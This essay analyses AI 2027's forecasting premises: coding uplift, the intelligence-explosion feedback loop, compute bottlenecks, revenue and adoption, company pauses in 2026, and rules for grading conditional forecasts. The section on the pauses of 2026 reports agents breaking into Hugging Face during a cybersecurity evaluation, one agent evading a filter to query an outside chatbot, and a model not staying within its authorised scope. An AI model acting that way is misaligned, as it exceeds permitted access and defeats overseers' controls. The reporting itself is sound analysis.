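| Doubling time | 8 months | 4.2 | June 2029 |
| Uplift required | 10 | 3.2 | December 2027 |
| Uplift required | 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Uplift required | 100 | 6.6 | May 2029 |

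Because the growth is exponential, raising the required uplift from 20 to 100 delays the Automated Coder by only a year. The starting uplift matters more, at least near the bottom of its range, where AI's contribution is a small fraction of what Kokotajlo assumes. Taking the surveys at face value, with an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, puts the Automated Coder in May 2027. An uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of 8 months put it around the start of 2031.

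Self-reports distort the starting value more than the doubling time. If staff always claim three times the true gain above 1, every reported gain is three times too large, but the doubling time is correct. Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 fits that discount, since a reported speedup of 4, which is a gain of 3, becomes a true speedup of 2. But the doubling time will be wrong if the exaggeration grows, as it might when a company's staff get more excited with each release.

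Applying the same discount to the 12 reported in October gives an uplift of 4.7. Starting from that figure, the model would reach 20 in October 2027, seven months earlier than before. But the October polls asked about people's work in general, not just coding, and METR gave them hardly any weight, so they are a poor reason to move the date.

A larger doubt is whether the doubling will stay steady. At an uplift of 2, people spend half as long on each piece of code as they did without AI, and at 20 they spend a twentieth as long. To get from 2 to 20, AI has to take over nine-tenths of the coding work that people were still doing in August 2026, which presumably includes the parts that are hardest for AI. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded on only a quarter of the tasks that involved code for running finished models. Lifland and colleagues, however, expect the doublings to get somewhat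 faster, and their forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

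## Does the speed-up feed on itself

In AI 2027, superintelligence follows automated coding within months. That pace depends on the scenario's third premise, that faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster again. If AI made research twice as fast and the gains stopped there, powerful AI would arrive sooner, but superintelligence would not follow so quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in 1965, writing that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

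Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but think "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if AI took over all AI research, progress could still slow down, either because each improvement is harder to find than the last or because research runs short of something other than labour.

### The condition for acceleration

Software efficiency is how capable a model developers can train with a given amount of computation. It doubles when they can train an equally good model with half the computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rose about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, measured by the computation needed to match GPT-2.

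Whether the loop accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the cumulative research effort of people and AI doubles.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then gives the company twice as much research labour from the same chips. If *r* is 2, software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative effort grows by a factor of 1.41, the square root of 2. Each doubling needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, but the company has twice the labour to do it, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple each time. Each doubling then needs four times as much new research, still with only twice the labour, and takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

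2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows the number of months for each doubling if the first takes a year.

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 31 years |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 4 years |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.8 years |

With an *r* of 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, because *r* has to fall as software approaches the best that the chips allow. With an *r* of 1.2, progress accelerates so slowly that five doublings still take four years. The pace of AI 2027 therefore requires software to be improving quickly when AI takes over the research, and *r* to stay well above 1 for some time.

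### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated this pace in *Takeoff Forecast*, one of the supplements to AI 2027. They split the path from superhuman coder to superintelligence into steps. For each step, they estimated how long people would need to improve the software that far without AI's help or more training compute, and how many times faster AI would make the work. The table gives their median estimates, starting from a superhuman coder in March 2027.

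| Step | Time for humans alone | Research multiplier | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

The 4 years leave out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The last column comes from simulations, but a formula gives nearly the same results. If the multiplier rises smoothly from *m*₁ to *m*₂ during a step that would take people *L* years, the step takes

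*L* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

years. Nearly all of the speed comes from the rising multiplier. The three steps add up to 118 years of human research, which would take almost 24 years if the multiplier stayed at 5. The work gets about five times harder at each step, but the multiplier grows at least as fast.

The medians add up to about nine months, as in the story. The simulations had a longer median, 13 months, because slow cases can take decades longer. The 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

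The 19 years depend on an estimate of *r*. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace would produce an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and that another 5 would produce one equal to its best. Those 5 years add 0.58 of a doubling to cumulative effort. They thought the improvement from median to best would make the AI's labour about five times as valuable, which is 2.3 doublings, so *r* is about 4. Their *r* counts the value of the AI's labour, which includes its quality, so it can be higher than an *r* for software efficiency alone. If the second stage took 10 years instead of 5, *r* would be 2.3, close to the best guess of 2 that Tom Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, made in 2022. The next step would then take people 60 years without AI, or about 11 months with it.

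The multiplier of 25 is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied their guesses for each way automated researchers could help, got 417, and decided this felt too high. Two other methods, based on surveys, gave 26 and 24. They found this agreement surprising and relied on it, but both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. They got that factor by asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

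### The AI Futures Model and Davidson's toy model

That month the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, a single model of both timelines and takeoff. Its speed-ups before full coding automation are lower than those in the AI 2027 forecasts, which is a large part of why its forecast date for that milestone was about three to five years later.

The model works in a loop. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and it determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. Coding labour and chips determine how many experiments the company can run, and taste determines how much it gains from each. The results raise software efficiency, which raises effective compute again, though each gain is harder to find than the last. Once AI does all the coding, more code adds little without more chips, so the speed of the takeoff depends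 mostly on how quickly taste improves.

Lifland and colleagues have to specify in their forecasting model how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, which they can estimate from time horizons, coding uplift or revenue. In August 2026 they changed how software improvements take effect. Before, a better algorithm could improve the AI researchers at once. Now they simulate the training runs of the leading AI model, because a company usually has to train a new model before it benefits from a discovery. If a training run takes two months, the company is limited to six rounds of the feedback loop a year. Each round can include many discoveries, so progress can still be fast, but the change makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

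The model then did badly in its first months of use. In August, Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report on Anthropic, so they kept only the simulated runs that match it. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI mostly assists Anthropic's staff. Filtering the runs also can't fix a mistake in the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

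Davidson's toy model is much simpler. It predicts superintelligence in around a year if there is a "software-only singularity", in which software progress keeps accelerating without more chips. That requires an *r* above 1. The time to superintelligence depends mainly on *r* and on how much AI already speeds up research.

A rough calculation shows how such a model can produce a timeline. Software efficiency has been growing about threefold a year, so it doubles every 7.6 months. If AI speeds up overall progress 1.7-fold, and half of normal progress comes from extra chips, software improves 2.4 times as fast and doubles in 3.2 months. With an *r* of 2, each later doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes 11 months. With an *r* of 1.2, it takes 29 months. But the calculation assumes research effort already rises in proportion to software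 efficiency, which can't be true while people do so much of the research.

### Experiments that need chips

The main objection to a software-only singularity is that automated AI researchers would still need chips to run experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

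Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company raises its ratio of labour to compute by σ per cent. When labour *L* and compute *C* matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research effort is

effort = [½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

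The table holds compute at 1 and shows how much effort rises as labour grows. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *C*.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 1.25 | 3.6 | 96 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on research effort, and near that ceiling better software barely speeds up research. The loop then stops accelerating even if *r* is high. Today's speed-ups are weak evidence of whether that ceiling exists, because ten times the labour gives similar results whether σ is 0.8 or 1.25. With a thousand times the labour, the results differ by a factor of more than ten.

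In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Outsiders don't know whether experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. If they do, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer useful experiments each year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or at least asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the chips.

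In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander replies that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that better algorithms account for about half of AI's scaling since 2020. But researchers found those algorithms while their companies were also adding chips very quickly, so this doesn't show that they would have found them, or gained as much from them, with a fixed number of chips.

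Some evidence suggests that they would have gained less. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many discoveries seem to give their full benefit only with a lot of compute. In an extreme version, ability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. A company with compute of 100 then doubles its ability by raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100, but gains nothing by raising it further until it gets more chips. I find no comparably direct evidence on the other side.

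Kokotajlo and Lifland reply in more detail that automated coders could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, or test an idea on a smaller model. A company could also give all its chips to its best team for a while, since that team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code. They estimated that, with these savings, coding about 100 times faster would speed up software progress about fivefold.

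Beyond that, they rely on research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, which can raise the ceiling. If unlimited labour can only double research effort, researchers who choose experiments three times as well can still get six times the original progress from the same chips. The eight researchers they surveyed thought a company staffed entirely by its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median people, with better choice of experiments accounting for a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better at choosing experiments than the best humans. No data exist for that range. They base the estimate on seeing no sharp drop in returns near the top of the human range.

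Their estimate of the compute bottleneck also rests on little evidence. They asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their normal speed. They lowered this to 40%, because work at leading companies uses more compute, and calculated that staff who thought 30 times faster would make progress about seven times as fast. A similar calculation gives 14 times as fast with the poll's median answer and 3 times with its lowest, 20%.

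### Harder ideas and uneven gains

Even with enough chips, good ideas may run out. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort had risen while research productivity fell across many industries, products and firms. Because *r* already includes such diminishing returns, they don't rule out acceleration. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point using the examples of writing, printing and digital networks, which let more people build on one another's results. Progress can speed up in calendar time if the number of contributors grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

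Adding people to a project speeds it up less when its steps have to happen in order. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this by assuming that 30 times as many researchers would make only about three times as much progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by the economist Philip Trammell in which, judging by the title, he argues that this limit could delay a singularity even after AI automates research.

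AI may also speed up only the parts of research where it can check its own work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model on its chips. If kernels now use 50% of what the chips can do, perfect kernels would only double efficiency. Or suppose a model needs two computations that each use half its compute, and AI learns to do one of them with almost none. Total compute use falls by about half, then stops falling until someone improves the other computation. For a few months, either case would look like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

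The loop could also produce systems that are excellent at AI research and mediocre at other work. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating research isn't enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with fast progress in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier fields. But they note that a narrow system might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help with everything else.

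### Chips, memory and power

*Takeoff Forecast* leaves hardware out of the loop because factories take a long time to mass-produce a better chip. Even so, the world's total computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by about 35. If a company started with the 2 gigawatts that AI 2027 gives OpenBrain in 2025 and grew at the same rate, it would need 70 gigawatts after three years, roughly the output of 70 large nuclear reactors, unless its chips became more efficient. It would also need 35 times as much memory if each chip needed as much as before.

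Power plants and chip factories take years to build, and neighbours often object to datacentres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Money can also run short. Better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and this second loop strengthens the first. But spending on chips can't outgrow the economy forever.

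These limits matter most if the software loop is weak. A takeoff that lasted less than a year would run mostly on chips that companies already had or had ordered. But if software can't sustain the acceleration by itself, progress will keep its pace only while companies can keep adding chips and people. An electricity shortage in 2028 could then delay superintelligence by years.

### How strong the loop is now

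Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop with public data. AI doesn't yet do all the research, so research effort needn't double when software efficiency does, and they replace the simple condition that *r* exceeds 1 with a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to ability) × (response of ability to software efficiency) > 1.

One estimate of the return to research, *r*, is about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. Doubling software efficiency adds an estimated 4.5 points to AI ability as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the speed-up to sustain itself, each point then has to raise research effort by about 15%.

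They estimate the actual rise at about 9% a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast. A rise of 9% a point, compounded over 16 points, gives that fourfold gain. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%, so with no extra people or chips, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last.

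So the authors conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that it appears to be strengthening. The result depends heavily on the inputs. Their listed estimates of annual growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to 10-fold, and they think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. This table repeats the calculation with other values. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

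| Growth of software efficiency per year | Product if staff are 2 times as fast | Product if staff are 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

If the highest estimates are all right, the loop was already strong enough in the spring. That is unlikely, because the survey figure covers people's own work, and research also depends on chips that AI doesn't speed up. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year, which would mean a lower *r* for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

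But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. Anthropic's surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 only seven months before it reached 4. If the first 8 points raised uplift to 1.25 and the last 8 raised it to 4, each of the last 8 added about 15%, almost exactly the threshold. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

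METR's more recent assessment, made from inside Anthropic, found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the following 12 months, a period that covers most of 2027. Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the visit. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. The finding also doesn't establish that the loop sustains itself, since Anthropic could keep progress going for a year by adding chips and staff.

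People at the leading companies are also asking what would follow if the loop did sustain itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Davidson, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI would complete the loop, but progress would accelerate only if each successor improved the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

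## Adoption, money and deliberate slowdowns

The fourth premise is that nothing outside the AI labs stops AI from improving. Progress could stop if chips or power run short, if customers adopt AI too slowly to pay for the next generation of models, or if people decide to slow development.

Slow adoption would not by itself prove the scenarios wrong. Powerful AI exists as soon as one company has it, but it can transform the economy only after millions of firms buy it, learn to trust it and reorganise their work around it. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but the robot factories come in 2028. Ordinary growth and employment figures at the end of 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about whether powerful AI existed.

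### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". A "normal" technology in their sense can still be a major one, and Narayanan compares AI's importance with that of electricity or the internet, according to the magazine Prospect.

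"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In slides for a talk, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and a later stage of adaptation. He also points to a large gap between models and products, since testing a model doesn't establish whether anything built on it is useful.

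Each stage has its own speed. A model can improve every few months, but a law firm using it still has to check its citations, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Safety concerns slow adoption most where errors hurt people, as Narayanan and Kapoor found when they studied hospital trials of AI that predicts medical conditions.

Supporters of short timelines reply that none of this applies to AI research, because the companies that build the models are also the first to use them and don't have to win over customers or regulators first. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Until AI can take over AI research, the argument behind AI 2027 requires fast adoption only at companies like this one. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms,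 which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, is therefore compatible with AI 2027's forecast for the laboratories.

I think this reply is correct about adoption, but adopting a tool quickly doesn't make it work. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its own researchers give them. So the gap between models and useful products can exist inside a laboratory too, although METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration suggests the gap hasn't stopped AI from helping.

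### Revenue

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Excluding Google's Gemini, he found the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing as fast once it could no longer take market share from OpenAI.

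Anthropic's filings for its November stock market listing give a first answer. The table combines figures from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The last column shows how much revenue would grow in a year if each quarter's growth continued.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth since the previous quarter | Growth over a year at that rate |
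|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About 130% | About 30-fold |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 36-fold |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6-fold |

Growth in the third quarter was much closer to OpenAI's usual rate than to Anthropic's. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue, according to Nolan, but growth without them would still have been only 52%. One quarter isn't enough to establish a trend, and a shortage of chips may have limited sales. Even so, the slowdown favours Todd's more cautious reading, that Anthropic was catching up in the market.

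OpenAI's figures are less certain. Its annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). In August 2026 The Business Times reported more than $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Six weeks later Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported almost $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). The August figure implies growth of about threefold a year, and the September figure about fivefold.

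By autumn, the two companies were together earning about $140 billion a year, taking the higher figure for OpenAI. That is less than half of one per cent of American economic output, roughly $30 trillion, so AI has not transformed the economy yet. But if their revenue tripled every year, it would equal a tenth of today's output in under three years. Either growth slows sharply before 2030, or AI spreads much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Revenue is still low enough to support their view, but its growth is evidence for short timelines, though less clearly since the third quarter.

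Revenue also matters because it pays for chips. Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion, mostly on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can't meet those commitments unless it grows much more. But it is unlikely to run out of money in 2027. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, and at the end of September it had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Slow adoption would hurt it later, when larger payments are due.

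### Use, profit and finished software

Adoption looks much slower when measured by the share of firms using AI. In the United States, that share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. If AI does so at this pace, half of all firms will use it in a little over three years and 90% in about nine.

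This favours Narayanan and Kapoor, especially since a firm can use AI without changing much about how it works. But the survey doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. Financial Express reports a revenue retention rate of about 900% at Anthropic, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. So AI use within firms that already have it is growing much faster than the number of firms using it. A survey of firms would miss most of that growth, and would also miss a single laboratory that had automated its research.

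McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The normal-technology view predicts this, because companies can buy a tool long before they learn to profit from it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 37% figure doesn't capture growth in the effect at firms that already had one, and competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers as lower prices.

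The most worrying figure for supporters of short timelines comes from software, where firms adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. Someone still has to decide what is worth building, test it and find users.

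That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. It also matters for AI research, where coding is only one step. But less may be lost between code and result there, because an AI company can benefit from a better training method without needing downloads. METR's estimate measures that result more directly.

### The pauses of 2026

In *AI 2027*, the leading company doesn't seriously consider stopping until October 2027. Real companies began slowing parts of their work in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

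In late September OpenAI went further and announced a pause in most training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces the decision to an agent that had evaded a filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

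Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. More than 1,100 people had signed a July letter on the subject, *Pacing the Frontier*. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

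In September Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and talks with China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* shows that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so its broad pause probably lasted no more than eight weeks. METR's visit to Anthropic overlapped with the summer and autumn pauses, but METR's researchers still concluded that the company was moving about twice as fast as before.

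On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* (Global News) reports that this moved the start from November to January, and that Anthropic used the time partly to fix over 18,000 security issues. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is therefore a real sacrifice for a company in that race, although it only slightly changes a forecast that spans years.

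Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. If six more generations of Claude remain before a critical point, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

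The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

days. If *k* is 1.5, each 14-day wait costs less than 5 days, and six of them cost 28. Six waits of 90 days would cost 180.

Critics want much more than Amodei has proposed. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI said nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until federal regulation is in place. Such a law could delay powerful AI by years. Lotz notes that calls for restrictions are growing as the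 balance of power in Washington shifts, but Trump remains president and opposes a slowdown.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

These pauses make forecasts harder to test. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published the following dates for an Automated Coder, assuming companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
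| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A conditional forecast is like a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. It is useful because it separates how fast the technology could advance from what companies and governments will allow. If a pause delays a training run by a year and the Automated Coder arrives a year late, the forecaster was still right about the technology.

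But the August condition is so strict that it has already been broken. OpenAI and Anthropic both went slower that autumn than they technically could have, so on a literal reading nothing that happens in 2027 can count against those dates. In November Lifland and colleagues used a looser condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", for their forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. That is better, but the meaning of "substantial" could still be disputed afterwards, because a forecaster whose prediction fails could point to any of the year's pauses and a critic could dismiss all of them as publicity.

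Both sides can prevent this by agreeing beforehand on which events count and how far each moves the date. The rule could look like this:

1. Only a deliberate decision to hold back training, or the use of models in research, counts as a slowdown. A chip shortage, a failed training run or a postponed public release does not.
2. A law, a company's legal filing or an outside evaluator has to confirm it.
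3. A complete stop to work on new capabilities moves the date by its full length. A delay to one part of the work, while other research continues, moves it by half.
4. The date moves only by as much as the first company to arrive was delayed.
5. If a law stops the work at every leading company for more than six months, both sides call off the bet.

The second rule matters because outsiders can't see most pauses. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the companies could better confirm a pause, but Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they aren't getting the full access the companies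 promised.

Published measurements would help too. OpenAI has released figures for the perplexity of its base models over time and, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, has asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it should eventually fall more slowly if pretraining is really slowing down.

The table applies the third rule to the events since September, assuming that an evaluator confirms them all and that Anthropic trains three more frontier models before November 2027.

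| Event | Length | Share counted | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's broad pause | At most 8 weeks | All | At most 8 weeks |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | – | None | None |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | 6 weeks | Half | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day waits | 6 weeks in total | Half | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | – | None | None |

If Anthropic reaches powerful AI first, Kokotajlo's median moves six weeks, from November 2027 to about the end of the year. If OpenAI does, it moves to January 2028 at the latest, and if a company that never paused does, it stays the same. How much of each delay should count is open to dispute, but even counting every delay in full would add only about three months, so the pauses so far can't explain a forecast that turns out to be a year too early.

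Forecasters can also publish an unconditional probability next to the conditional one. Suppose someone gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a substantial slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall probability is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

Readers can check that 50% against events whether or not anyone pauses. To give it, the forecaster must also state how likely a slowdown is, which the conditional forecast leaves out.

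Cancelling too many forecasts would also bias the results. Companies are most likely to pause when their models alarm them, so the cancelled forecasts would tend to come from the futures where AI advances fastest. The remaining futures would be disproportionately slow, and forecasts that were right about the technology would look too fast. Moving a forecast's date after a pause, instead of cancelling it, keeps the fast futures in the test.

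## Turning a scenario into claims that can be graded

A detailed scenario is likely to be wrong somewhere, even if its author is good at forecasting. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening as described, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% each, it is about 35%. But at 80% each, eight steps come true on average, so a scenario that gets eight right and two wrong has done as well as its author should have expected.

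The steps of AI 2027 aren't independent, because most of them depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI is equally likely to improve quickly, which gives each of ten steps a 95% chance, or slowly, which gives each a 65% chance. Each step then has an 80% chance overall, and the chance that all ten happen is 31%, compared with 11% if they were independent. However closely the steps are linked, the chance of all ten can't exceed 80%, the chance of each step alone.

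Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, makes a similar objection to the 193 pages of research behind AI 2027. Lunt writes that an argument that long probably depends on a chain of reasoning, and that each link adds uncertainty "until the whole thing is worthless". The objection is fair when a conclusion needs every link. Superintelligence by December 2027 needs a superhuman coder and then a steep rise in the research multiplier, but not 10,000 protesters in Washington. A quick way to find the steps that matter is to remove one and check whether the conclusion still follows. Without the theft of Agent-2's weights, for example, OpenBrain's research would go just as fast, but the company and the government would have less reason to fear China and more reason to slow down.

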